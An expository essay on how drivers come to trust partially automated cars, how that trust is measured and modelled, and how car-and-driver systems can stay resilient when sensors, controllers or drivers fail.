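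People with a trusting personality do not necessarily overtrust automation. In an experiment that Lee and See cite, people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of its failures, while low scorers detected 18.7%.

### What 1,000 trips without a failure show

A driver who commutes with assisted driving twice a day, 250 days a year, makes 1,000 trips in two years. If every trip has the same independent chance p of a failure, the chance that the driver sees no failure in those two years is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰.

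| True failure rate | Chance of 1,000 trips without a failure |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 trips | 0.004% |
| 1 in 334 | 5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% |

The driver can therefore reject, with 95% confidence, any failure rate above about 1 in 334 trips. But the record does little to distinguish a rate of 1 in 1,000 from one of 1 in 10,000. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in 100,000, the driver would need about 300,000 trips without a failure, which would take 600 years.

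Drivers learn even less about rare hazards. Suppose the car comes upon a stopped vehicle on one trip in 500 and misses half of them. It then fails on one trip in 1,000, so 37% of owners would see no failure in two years, assuming they make about 1,000 trips in that time. A careful driver may also brake before finding out whether the car would have, and a software update can make what the driver has learned out of date.

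A system that is nearly always right is hard to judge because the driver sees it work hundreds of times and almost never sees it fail. Even a correct estimate of its failure rate does not settle how much to rely on it. If the system fails once in 1,000 trips, a driver who makes 500 trips a year can be 99.9% sure that it will not fail tomorrow morning, but will still experience a failure about every two years. Whether it is reasonable to look away depends on what happens if the system fails while nobody is watching.

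### How researchers measure trust

Most researchers measure trust by asking people about it. In *Planning for Automated Vehicles with Human Trust*, Sheng, Pakdamanian and colleagues (2021) used four questions, each answered from 1 to 7: how well the person could predict the car's behaviour, how far they could count on it, how much faith they had that it would cope with similar incidents, and how much they trusted it overall. The researchers averaged the four answers, which can hide large differences between them. A driver who knows that the car always brakes too late might answer 7, 2, 1 and 2, which gives the same average as answering 3 to every question.

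Questionnaires also interrupt the drive, so other researchers record gaze, assuming that people look away from the road more when they trust the car. Takeovers are even easier to record, but drivers take over for many reasons, such as wanting to use a different exit. Sensor errors can also switch the automation off, which could look like a loss of trust in a log of the drive. Some Tesla drivers in *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* said they got warnings to hold the wheel when they were already holding it, and one said the automation then switched off.

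Drivers can report less trust in an automated car yet rely on it more. *Presenting system uncertainty in automotive UIs for supporting trust calibration in autonomous driving* (Helldin, Falkman and colleagues, 2013) reports a simulator study in which some drivers saw a display of the uncertainty in the car's ability to drive itself. These drivers reported less trust than the others but spent more time looking away from the road. They also took control faster when they had to, perhaps because they could see from the display when it was safe to look away. The questionnaire measured attitude and the gaze record measured reliance, so an engineer who substituted one for the other would have misjudged these drivers.

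### The Gothenburg test-track study

Victor and colleagues tested 106 people in three experiments. The result mentioned earlier, that some drivers hit an obstacle they were looking at, comes from 76 of these people, who supervised a Volvo on a test track near Gothenburg for half an hour. *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) describes the set-up and analyses the videos in detail.

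A safety driver in the back seat controlled the car, which followed another car at up to 70 km/h. Sixteen participants had read instructions and 60 had received classroom training. The researchers had told all of them to supervise continuously and given examples of things the car could not handle, including objects in the lane. Anyone who looked away too long or too often got a reminder. Thirty participants also had to keep their hands on the wheel.

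Then a garbage bag or an inflatable car appeared in the lane. Participants could first see it from 206 metres away, about 11 seconds before reaching it, but the car in front then hid it. When that car swerved out of the lane, the object reappeared about 60 metres ahead. The Volvo neither braked nor gave a warning. Under the braking assumptions used earlier for the San Antonio crash, the Volvo needed 23 metres to stop, so the driver had 1.9 seconds to start braking.

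Of the 76 drivers, 21 crashed (28%, 95% confidence interval 19% to 39%). Some of the 21 never put their hands on the wheel, but the rule about holding it did not affect how drivers responded. The crash rate also did not seem to depend on whether the object was a garbage bag or a car, so drivers probably did not simply judge the bag harmless. Afterwards, 95% of those who crashed said they had expected the car to act.

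All 21 also reported high trust in the car's ability to handle the object, but they gave this rating after the crash, when "I trusted the car" was a natural explanation for having done nothing. Pipkorn and colleagues report that 74% of the drivers who avoided the object had also expected the car to act or had been unsure. Most of these drivers still realised that they had to do something.

The 21 drivers were looking at the object in the final seconds, but 70% of them had paid little attention to the road ahead during the half-hour before. Because all 76 drivers had received instructions, the experiment cannot show how many more would have crashed without them. It does show that a driver can know the rules, look at the danger and still wait for the car to act.

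### Trust as a hidden state

A controller can only estimate the driver's trust, because no sensor measures it. One way to do this is with a partially observable Markov decision process, a model for choosing actions when part of the situation is hidden. Sheng and colleagues used one to choose a car's route.

| Part of the model | What it contains |
|---|---|
| State | The car's position, the incident ahead (none, a pedestrian, an obstacle or an oncoming truck), whether the car can handle it, and the driver's trust u |
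| Actions | The car's choice of road, and the driver's choice whether to take over, which the car can only predict |
| Observation | The trust û that the driver reports, from 1 to 7 |
| Reward | If the car handles the incident: 3 for a pedestrian, 2 for an obstacle, 1 for a truck. If it fails: −9, −6 and 0. If the driver takes over: 0. For an empty road: 5 |

Trust changes from one incident to the next according to

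u_next ~ N(αu + β, σ²)

û ~ N(u, σ_u²)

where N(m, s²) is a normal distribution with mean m and variance s². The numbers α, β and σ depend on the incident and on whether the driver took over. Sheng and colleagues estimated them from 100 people online, who each watched videos of nine incidents and said whether they would take over.

This example uses illustrative values of α = 0.9, β = 0.8, σ² = 0.25 and σ_u² = 0.5. The controller starts with a trust estimate of 4 and a variance of 1. The car stops for a pedestrian, and the driver lets it. The controller then predicts a trust of 0.9 × 4 + 0.8 = 4.4, with a variance of 0.9² × 1 + 0.25 = 1.06. When the driver reports a trust of 5, the controller moves its estimate 1.06/(1.06 + 0.5) = 0.68 of the way from 4.4 to 5, which gives 4.8, and the variance falls to 0.34.

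The model also predicts takeovers. Higher trust raises b, the driver's belief that the car will cope, and the chance that the driver leaves the car in charge is

P = S(b·r_s + (1 − b)·r_f)

where r_s and r_f are the rewards for success and failure and S(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). Before a pedestrian, a driver with b = 0.9 leaves the car in charge 86% of the time and one with b = 0.7 only 35%. A controller could also run this backwards. If both values of b were equally likely at first, one takeover would raise the probability of the lower one to 82%, as long as the driver had not taken over for some unrelated reason.

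Including trust in the model made the formula fit the online answers better (a log-likelihood of −359, compared with −447 without it) and also changed the route. Both routes contained a truck, an empty stretch, an obstacle and a pedestrian. The planner without trust in its model put the pedestrian first. The trust-based planner started with the truck, an easy incident, and left the pedestrian until last, so that drivers would be more willing to leave that harder incident to the car. In a simulator, the 11 people on the trust-based route took over less often than the 11 on the other route and earned a significantly higher total reward.

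The model has clear weaknesses. With these rewards, the formula always predicts that at least 27% of drivers will take over for a truck, because P cannot exceed S(1) = 73%. None of the 22 drivers in the simulator did, and the chance of that would be about one in 1,000 at most if the formula were right. The online videos contained no crashes or near-crashes, so they provided no data on trust after a failure. Trust did not always rise after a success either. On the route that began with the pedestrian, average trust dropped sharply at the pedestrian, although the car stopped as it should.

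Jeevanandam and Jain (2026), in *A General Set-Based Framework for Cognitive State Estimation*, estimate a range of possible values, which avoids assuming a normal distribution. Suppose a driver reports a trust of 0.60 on a scale from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05, and reporting bias is at most 0.10. Rounding to the nearest step can add an error of up to 0.025, so the true value lies between 0.475 and 0.725. If the model predicted a value between 0.65 and 0.90, the true value must lie where the two ranges overlap, between 0.65 and 0.725.

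In a Level 3 simulator study with 20 people, researchers estimated each person's perceived risk, workload and trust, and worked out which of the three affected that person's reliance. The estimates predicted automation use 15 to 60 seconds ahead better than a standard probabilistic method did. For most participants, they were at least 75% consistent with the test data, but the estimates were ranges, and a range can be consistent with the data simply because it is wide. The automation also never failed during the experiment.

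### Explanations and displays

When a car explains its actions to calibrate the driver's trust, the results depend on what it explains. *Why did my car just do that?* (Koo, Kwac and colleagues, 2015) compared messages in a simulator in which the car braked by itself. Drivers who heard only what the car was doing ("the car is braking") drove worse, while those who heard why ("obstacle ahead") drove better and liked the messages more. Drivers who heard both drove most safely but found it unpleasant.

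Explanations may also improve understanding without changing trust. In *Why Do I Have to Drive Now?*, Körber, Prasch and Bengler (2018) explained takeover requests to some drivers after the event. These drivers felt they understood the system better, but their trust and acceptance did not differ from the others'. Calibration means bringing trust closer to what the car can do, which may require lowering it, so the lack of an increase is not in itself a failure.

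*The more you know* (Kraus, 2019) reports two simulator studies that measured trust repeatedly during a drive. Trust rose during the first uneventful minutes, fell after a malfunction and recovered as the car continued to drive well. Among drivers who had heard about the system's limits beforehand, trust did not fall. Such information can keep a driver from abandoning a useful system after one mistake. The quick recovery of trust among the other drivers is less reassuring, because a few minutes without a problem are no evidence that the fault has gone.

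### Names and marketing

Drivers form expectations before they first sit in the car. Slides on a US government research project, presented at SAE International (2018), list news reports, articles and blogs among the sources of these expectations.

A system's name can also affect how much drivers trust it. In *What's in a name?*, Teoh (2020) surveyed about 2,000 drivers on what they thought was safe with five Level 2 systems, giving the systems' names but not the brands. Of those asked about "Autopilot", 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with 33% or less for each of the other names. But many people will have recognised Tesla's system and remembered what they had read about it, so the survey cannot separate the effect of the name from that of the publicity. It also measured opinions rather than how owners use the systems.

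In December 2025 the California Department of Motor Vehicles adopted a judge's finding that Tesla's use of "Autopilot" was misleading. A better name would remove one cause of overtrust, but the strongest cause, the car's good record, would remain. The drivers near Gothenburg had no brand name to mislead them and had received instructions about the system's limits, yet more than a quarter of them crashed after half an hour of smooth driving.

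### Trust over weeks and months

Most experiments last an hour or less, so there is little evidence about lasting changes. Reagan and colleagues (2021), in *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial*, gave 20 volunteers cars to use for a month. By the end of the month, drivers with a system that controlled both steering and speed were more than twice as likely as at the beginning to show signs of disengagement, such as handling a phone or taking both hands off the wheel. Only about half of the volunteers had that system, and the cameras recorded their reliance on it rather than their trust in it.

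Interviews can cover longer periods but depend on memory. In *I use it too liberally*, Nordhoff and Hagenzieker asked drivers to reflect on their use of partial automation, and the title suggests that at least one of them knew they were overdoing it. Such a driver does not need to be taught the system's limits, because they already rely on it more than they think they should. A questionnaire about trust might miss this problem completely.

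### Whether the car should manage the driver's trust

A controller that can estimate a person's trust can also try to change it. *Human Trust-based Feedback Control* (2020) describes a decision aid that infers trust from whether people follow its recommendations, and workload from how long they take to respond. It then adjusts how much information it shows them. For cars, Jeevanandam and Jain suggest giving drivers more time to take over if their trust exceeds the car's reliability. Oishi and colleagues want automation that prevents over-reliance and even deliberate misuse.

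The safety case for influencing drivers' trust is that drivers cannot calibrate it alone. Two years of smooth commuting will not reveal a rare failure, and a quarter of the Gothenburg drivers waited for the car to act despite instructions. The manufacturer may have records from millions of trips and knows some of the car's limits exactly. If a driver has stopped checking the road as the car approaches conditions in which it often fails, it would be strange to withhold a warning to avoid influencing them.

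Critics can reply that influence easily becomes manipulation. The route planner that Sheng and colleagues built told drivers nothing false. It arranged their experiences so that they would leave the pedestrian to the car. That was harmless because they assumed a car that always succeeds, but the reward table would give the same advice for a dangerous one. If the car fails with probability q, leaving it in charge near a pedestrian is worth

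3(1 − q) − 9q = 3 − 12q

which is better than a takeover, worth 0, whenever q is below 1/4. A planner with these rewards would encourage drivers to trust a car that hit one pedestrian in five. No manufacturer would choose those numbers for a real car, but one that earns money when people use a feature has a similar reason to value use too highly.

In a simulator study with 91 people, de Winter and others at Delft University of Technology examined a system that takes over from a distracted driver without announcing that it is there. The idea is that people cannot rely on help they do not know about. The system may well make them safer, but it hides the car's abilities from the driver, who is still responsible, and it would work only until owners began to describe it online.

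A reasonable test of a measure for managing trust is whether it would still work if the driver knew about it. The warning "This car may not stop for stationary vehicles at this speed" works only if the driver understands it, and an earlier takeover request is just as useful to a driver who knows why it came early. A route arranged to build confidence would probably lose some of its effect if the driver knew, and a secret backup would lose its purpose. Controllers can manage trust without staging or concealing anything, by giving drivers accurate information at the right moment or by adjusting the car's speed and warnings.

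The remaining objection is that attributing a crash to overtrust blames the driver for a mistaken belief, although the car's track record, name and display all contributed to that belief. *Preface to the Special Issue on Assessment and Effectiveness of Driver Monitoring* notes that crash investigators have pointed both to drivers' overreliance and to manufacturers' ability to foresee the misuse. A displayed warning that the driver was relying too much on the car would give the manufacturer a convenient defence.

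That defence would be weak if an ordinary driver could not have coped anyway. In *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction*, 32 people drove a simulator with a Level 2 system that reached its limits in a bend, and all of them ended up in the oncoming lane. When the car later braked for no reason, 25 could not override it with the accelerator. Sixteen of the 32 had received information like that in a real owner's manual, so at least nine of the 25 had been given it. The study concludes that courts should reconsider what they expect of drivers.

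The controller's estimates of the driver's trust could also count against the manufacturer. If a car's log showed that the controller had rated the driver as dangerously overconfident for ten minutes and had kept driving at 75 mph, a court could ask why it had not slowed down.

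## Resilience when the controller or the driver fails

A sensor can fail even when the driver's trust in the automation is well calibrated. The outcome then depends on resilience, the ability of the driver and car together to maintain or regain safe driving after a fault, an attack or a situation nobody planned for.

### Four meanings of resilience

Engineers distinguish resilience from reliability, which describes how rarely something has failed so far. In Increment's interview *Dr. David D. Woods* (2021), Woods, one of the founders of resilience engineering, says reliability is a record of the past and a good guide only if the future resembles it. Redundancy means having a second component that can do the job if the first one fails.

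Researchers also use the word "resilience" in different ways, which *Four concepts for resilience* (Woods, 2015) sorts into four senses: rebound (recovering after a shock), robustness (withstanding disturbances), graceful extensibility (stretching when a surprise pushes a system past its limits) and sustained adaptability (remaining able to adapt as conditions change).

Suppose a car with camera-based lane centring is driving towards the setting sun on a motorway. *Why Autonomous Vehicles Are Not Ready Yet* (2023) explains that low sun can overexpose the image so that the software can't find the lane markings.

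| Quality | Example in low sun |
|---|---|
| Reliability | The camera worked on 999 of the last 1,000 trips, most of them at other times of day |
| Redundancy | A radar also measures the gap to the car ahead |
| Rebound | The road bends away from the sun and the car returns to normal driving |
| Robustness | The camera corrects its exposure, because its designers expected glare |
| Graceful extensibility | Sun and a dirty windscreen produce glare that nobody tested, and the car slows down and warns the driver while there is still time to act |
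| Sustained adaptability | The manufacturer studies such events and keeps changing the design as new problems appear |

*Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness* (Woods, 2018) describes brittleness, the opposite of graceful extensibility, as a rapid collapse of performance beyond a system's limits. For example, a brittle lane-centring system steers well until the lane markings disappear, then stops steering.

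In *Resilience is a Verb* (2018), Woods argues that the capacity to adapt must exist before a surprise and comes mainly from people. His examples include emergency medicine, space missions and web companies, where trained people work in teams and practise for surprises. A driver alone in a car has no colleagues to help and may not know that anything is wrong.

Improving one kind of resilience can weaken another. Energy Academic Group's *Practical Applications of Woods' Four Resilience Concepts* gives the example of composite power poles, which are sturdier than wooden ones but harder to replace. In a car, better exposure correction makes the camera more robust, but drivers see fewer failures and may be less ready for the next one.

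### Crashes in glare, fog and dust

NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes nine crashes, one fatal, involving Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a Level 2 system. In mid-2021 Tesla began to switch from cameras and radar to cameras alone, and introduced software to detect when the cameras' view had deteriorated. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, this software either failed to detect common conditions that impaired the view or alerted the driver only immediately before the crash.

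Tesla's analysis found that a later update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. Tesla has said publicly that a technique called "direct photon counting" eliminates the problem of glare, but in March 2026 NHTSA did not know when Tesla had introduced it or in which cars.

NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01*, a letter to Tesla dated 2 July 2026, states that the drivers may not have known that conditions had impaired the system or that they were responsible for stepping in. NHTSA asks how long the system takes to detect poor visibility and then to alert the driver.

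The investigation was then still open and had not established a defect. The nine crashes also do not show how often the system fails in glare. NHTSA suspects under-reporting, and in its letter it asks Tesla for the mileage driven with the system on. Just Auto's *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe* reports that the agency was also checking whether six more crashes were related.

### Whether a human backup makes the car safer

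The argument for relying on a human backup has four premises:

1. The driver notices that the controller has failed.
2. The driver has time to respond.
3. The driver acts well.
4. The driver's failures are independent of the controller's.
5. Therefore, the two together fail far less often than either would alone.

The driver can prevent a crash only if the first three premises all hold, so small weaknesses compound. If a driver notices 90% of failures, has time to respond to 90% of those and acts well in 90% of the remainder, the driver prevents only about 73% of the crashes. In the failed takeovers described earlier, different premises did not hold.

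The fourth premise makes the biggest difference to the numbers. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a controller misses one critical event in 10,000 and a driver misses one in 100. If their failures are independent, both miss

1/10,000 × 1/100 = 1 in 1,000,000

But if the driver relies on the controller and therefore misses half of the events that it misses, both miss

1/10,000 × 1/2 = 1 in 20,000

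which is 50 times as often.

*Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) makes the same point about pairs of neural networks. Multiplying their failure rates gives the right answer only if the failures are independent. In general,

P(both fail) = p₁p₂ + c

where p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates and c is the covariance, which measures how far the failures tend to coincide. In the example with reliance, c is about 0.000049, which corresponds to a correlation of only 0.05. A correlation that small would be negligible in many studies, but here it accounts for 98% of the joint failures.

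Testing the driver on all critical events would hardly reveal the problem. For example, if the controller misses 100 of a million events, an independent driver might miss one of those 100 and a relying driver 50. If both drivers miss 1% of the other 999,900 events, the relying driver's overall miss rate is 1.005%, compared with 1% for the independent driver. Researchers therefore have to test drivers on the events that the controller misses. They also have to include events that are hard for both driver and controller. The Michigan fault study did not include such events, because it never hid an obstacle from both at once.

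The driver who relies on the controller still prevents half of the crashes it would have caused. But drivers can also cause crashes by intervening when the controller is right. In this example, the driver would do more harm than good if mistaken interventions caused more than 50 crashes per million critical events.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on people who oversee AI-written software, says that people become less independent of the machine as they are exposed to it. It cites research by Parasuraman and Manzey in which experts became less vigilant when automation was consistently right and regained their vigilance when its reliability varied. The paper recommends asking people to form a judgement before they see the machine's answer, planting faults for them to find and having them practise without help.

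Deliberately introducing faults at motorway speed to train drivers would be dangerous, but regular stretches of manual driving would give them practice. The car could also ask the driver whether a lane change is safe before showing its own assessment. Neither measure would help a driver who can't see the hazard.

### Causes that blind both

Low sun can dazzle a driver as well as a camera. *Life-threatening motor vehicle crashes in bright sunlight* examined 11,095 crashes and found that bright sunlight was associated with a 16% higher risk (95% confidence interval 9% to 24%). The increase lasted through the morning and afternoon, so it does not isolate the effect of low sun. It suggests that sunlight can affect both the driver and the controller, even when the driver is not relying on the controller.

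Now suppose that one critical event in 1,000 happens in severe glare, where the controller misses 5% of events and an attentive driver misses 20%. The overall miss rates remain about one in 10,000 for the controller and one in 100 for the driver. For the last row of the table, suppose also that a driver who relies on the controller misses 80% of the events that the controller misses in glare, and half of those it misses elsewhere.

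| | Controller misses, per million events | Both miss, per million events |
|---|---|---|
| Independent failures | 100 | 1 |
| Shared glare, attentive driver | 100 | 10.5 |
| Reliance, no shared glare | 100 | 50 |
| Reliance and shared glare | 100 | 65 |

With these numbers, glare alone, by affecting both the driver and the controller, makes joint failures about ten times as common. Fog, heavy spray and worn lane markings could have a similar effect.

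*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) explains that engineers can often keep a hardware or software fault from spreading between components, but that weaknesses in performance are harder to separate. Sensors that work on different physical principles reduce shared weaknesses but do not eliminate them. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) adds that if manufacturers use redundancy to justify less testing, they must verify that the channels are independent or include the dependence in their calculations. Manufacturers should have to meet the same standard when they count the driver as one of the channels.

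### Driving with reduced capability

Most existing car functions are fail-safe, which usually means they switch off after a fault and leave the driver in control. *Challenges in Architecting Fully Automated Driving* (2019) points out that replacing the driver requires a fail-operational design, which keeps working after a fault. To do this, the system needs to detect the fault and identify what has failed.

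Detection is especially important in glare. According to *Perception and Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles Under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2021), designers commonly rely on other sensors that strong light does not affect, so the remaining task is to recognise the glare. The car keeps using bad images if the detector is not sensitive enough, but a detector that is too sensitive produces needless warnings that drivers may learn to ignore.

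The car can then slow down. Suppose glare reduces the distance at which it can recognise an obstacle to 60 metres, and it needs half a second to respond before braking at 4 m/s². From 30 m/s it would need 127.5 metres to stop. The highest safe speed, v, satisfies

0.5v + v²/8 = 60

which gives 20 m/s, or 72 km/h. Slowing from 30 to 20 m/s at a gentle 2 m/s² takes five seconds and 125 metres, so the car should start before the glare begins. It can often do so, because a clock and a map are enough to predict when the road will point towards a low sun. *The four cornerstones of resilience engineering* (2011) includes this kind of advance adjustment in its definition of resilience. Slowing down has its own risk, though, because dazzled drivers behind may not notice in time.

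A second controller can take over if the first one fails. *Architecting Safety Supervisors for High Levels of Automated Driving* (2019) proposes a main channel that drives and a supervisor that can take control from it. No single fault should disable the system, and the two channels should not share causes of failure. If the supervisor fails, the car must go to a minimal risk condition even if the main channel still works, because nothing could take over if the main channel then failed.

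When two controllers disagree, the car may have no way to tell which is right, so some designs use three and follow the majority. If each controller fails once in 10,000 events and the failures are independent, two or more fail in about one in 33 million events. But if 1% of each controller's failures come from a cause that disables all three, all three fail in about one in a million events.

If no controller can drive safely for long, the car has to stop without the driver's help. Stopping in a live lane is a poor choice in glare because drivers approaching from behind are looking into the same sun. A car that can still follow the road using radar and a map would do better to continue slowly to a hard shoulder.

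### A risk score that shifts authority

Wasif, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Human-in-the-Loop Framework with Adaptive Intrusion Response for Autonomous Vehicles*, propose a system called RAIL that responds to faults and attacks by degrees. A learned controller drives, and a person can override it at any time. RAIL uses three warning signals, each between 0 and 1:

- The steering signal, r₁, compares the planned curve with the one the car is following.
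- The collision signal, r₂, gets closer to 1 as the time to collision shrinks.
- The sensor signal, r₃, measures how unusual the readings from the lidar (a laser scanner) are.

RAIL combines them into one risk score:

R = 1 − (1 − 0.3r₁)(1 − 0.4r₂)(1 − 0.3r₃)

The score treats each weighted signal as a separate chance of danger and gives the chance that at least one is real. For signals of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.8, it is 1 − 0.94 × 0.76 × 0.76 = 0.46.

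When the score exceeds 0.3, RAIL selects a protective controller, or "shield", which might limit steering, add braking or cap the speed. It then blends the two commands:

u = (1 − α)·u_learned + α·u_shield

The shield's authority, α, rises with the risk, but RAIL limits how fast α can change. If the learned controller commands an acceleration of 1 m/s², the shield commands braking at 4 m/s² and α is 0.6, the car brakes at 2 m/s².

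With these weights, only the collision signal can raise the alarm by itself, although Wasif and colleagues write that a single strong signal is enough. Either of the other two signals gives a score of exactly 0.3 at its maximum, and the score must be above 0.3. Corrupted lidar readings would therefore trigger a shield only if another signal also rose. For example, the collision signal would rise if the readings showed a false obstacle ahead.

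RAIL also learns which shield to choose, counting a choice as successful if no takeover follows within a set time. An inattentive driver could therefore make a bad choice look successful, as with other methods that learn from takeovers.

The simulated attacks inserted false control commands or false lidar readings. The table compares RAIL with HAIM, an earlier method that treats the person as a mentor for the controller.

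| Attack and method | Reached the goal safely | Person took over | Crashed or left the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| False commands, RAIL | 68% | 37% | 34% |
| False commands, HAIM | 62% | 74% | 65% |
| False lidar readings, RAIL | 80% | 3% | 11% |
| False lidar readings, HAIM | 77% | 17% | 20% |

RAIL did better on every measure, but the figures for false commands are hard to interpret. By the paper's definitions, no run can both reach the goal safely and end in a crash, yet HAIM's figures for the two outcomes add up to 127%.

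Even without an attack, RAIL performed far worse than a human expert. It had 0.75 safety violations per run and reached the goal safely in 85% of runs, compared with 0.03 violations and 100% success for the expert. In a second simulator, its success rate was 41%. Its average speed in the first simulator was only 23 km/h, so the results give little evidence of how it would perform on motorways. Wasif and colleagues leave tests with car hardware and further study of people's workload and understanding to future work.

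### Learning controllers that withstand manipulated inputs

RAIL responds after its signals detect a problem. A project at the Georgia Institute of Technology and New York University aimed to make learning controllers harder to manipulate in the first place. The US National Science Foundation funded it from October 2022 to September 2025.

CPS-VO's *An Integrated Reactive and Proactive Adversarial Learning for Cyber-Physical-Human Systems* explains that controllers trained by reinforcement learning are vulnerable to accidental or deliberate disturbances in what they observe. The controllers can also miss some of the rewards they learn from. For example, if the record of a driver's takeover is lost, the controller may learn that the manoeuvre that preceded the takeover was acceptable.

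The researchers planned to use "proactive switching policies", in which the controller changes how it operates before an attack succeeds. This should make the controller more robust, force attackers to put more effort into deceiving it, and expose fewer weak points. If an attack works against only one of four policies and the car switches among them at random, the attack works about a quarter of the time.

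All four policies would have to be safe, and switching between controllers can make a car unstable even when each controller is stable. The project therefore also sought mathematical guarantees of stability, robustness and good performance.

In a poster on the project, Vamvoudakis and Jiang (2024) report testing a learned lane-change controller in simulation and in the laboratory, with road trials still to come. They also tested, in a flight simulator with a model of a small Cessna aircraft, a defence against manipulation. Much of the car research concerns automated cars among human-driven ones, and it does not show whether a person supervising from inside the car could follow a controller that deliberately varies how it operates.

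### When the driver fails

Many manufacturers sell systems that can stop the car if the driver becomes unresponsive. These systems detect missing or delayed use of the controls and stop the car if the delay passes a set limit.

The independence premise is more plausible here, because a driver's heart attack does not affect the car's cameras. The controller also needs to drive alone only briefly. Suppose it warns the driver for 25 seconds at 30 m/s, then brakes to a stop at 4 m/s², which takes another 7.5 seconds. If it normally needs the driver's help once every five hours, the chance of needing it during those 32.5 seconds is about 1 in 550. A controller that would be dangerous on its own for a whole journey may therefore be good enough for an emergency stop.

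The system must be able to steer before it can be sure that the driver is unconscious. A car drifting sideways at 0.5 m/s from the middle of a 3.5-metre lane crosses the line in less than two seconds, and confirming unconsciousness takes much longer.

False alarms are also a problem because real emergencies are rare. Suppose a driver passes out on one trip in a million, and the system wrongly detects this on one trip in 10,000. The system then produces about 100 false alarms for every real emergency. If the car warns the driver before stopping, and 99.9% of alert drivers respond, unnecessary stops fall to one in 10 million trips.

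The accelerator was fully down in the Katy crash. If the driver had passed out, as he told police, a system that checked only for missing inputs could have treated the pressure on the pedal as evidence that he was driving. A camera that detects closed eyes or a slumped body could help, but the car would also have to be designed to override the pedal.

### Help from outside the car

Remote assistance is another human fallback. A person at a control centre looks at data from the car and gives it information or advice, such as which way to go round a roadblock. In remote driving, the person steers and brakes instead.

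Remote staff are not drowsy from the journey, but they often see the road through the car's own cameras, so they can't see what glare hides from those cameras. They also need time to understand the scene, and a car at 30 m/s covers 300 metres in ten seconds. Remote assistance is therefore better suited to a car that has already slowed down or stopped.

One remote assistant may serve many cars, which works only while few need help at once. If 60 cars request help at once and three assistants each take one minute per request, the last car waits 20 minutes. Something similar happened in San Francisco in December 2025, when a power cut disabled traffic lights. Waymo said its robotaxis sent a surge of requests for confirmation, and that delays in answering them added to congestion. A driver in each car would have avoided this queue, but some drivers might have been asleep and unable to respond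 immediately.

### Measuring resilience

Definitions of resilience still varied widely when Woods reviewed them in 2015, and each sense calls for a different measure.

| Sense | Possible measure | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Rebound | Time until the car drives normally again | A car that never slows down in glare gets a perfect score until it crashes |
| Robustness | Share of known glare scenes the car handles | It leaves out scenes that nobody has thought of |
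| Graceful extensibility | Capacity left to respond when a surprise occurs | Engineers may overestimate what the driver can do |
| Sustained adaptability | Time from the first sign of a problem to a working remedy | A quick update may create new problems |

The Tesla investigation shows roughly how the last measure would work. The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla began to develop an update to its degradation detection on 28 June 2024, seven months later and one day after reporting the crash to NHTSA. A fair measure would run from when the manufacturer could first have known of the problem until an effective update had reached the cars.

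To assess graceful extensibility, Woods proposes measuring the risk of saturation, which compares a system's remaining capacity with what it will need. Suppose lane centring can apply at most 5 newton metres of steering torque, and a rising crosswind already requires 4. The car is still in the middle of its lane, but lane centring is using 80% of its capacity, and a gust that requires another 2 newton metres will push the car sideways. Displaying the remaining torque would give the driver a chance to grip the wheel more firmly before the gust.

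The same comparison applies to a takeover. If a driver needs five seconds to take over and the car can keep driving safely for ten, half of the available time is spare. If glare cuts the ten seconds to four, a takeover request will come too late. The car can estimate how long it can keep driving safely, but the time the driver needs varies from person to person and from one minute to the next.
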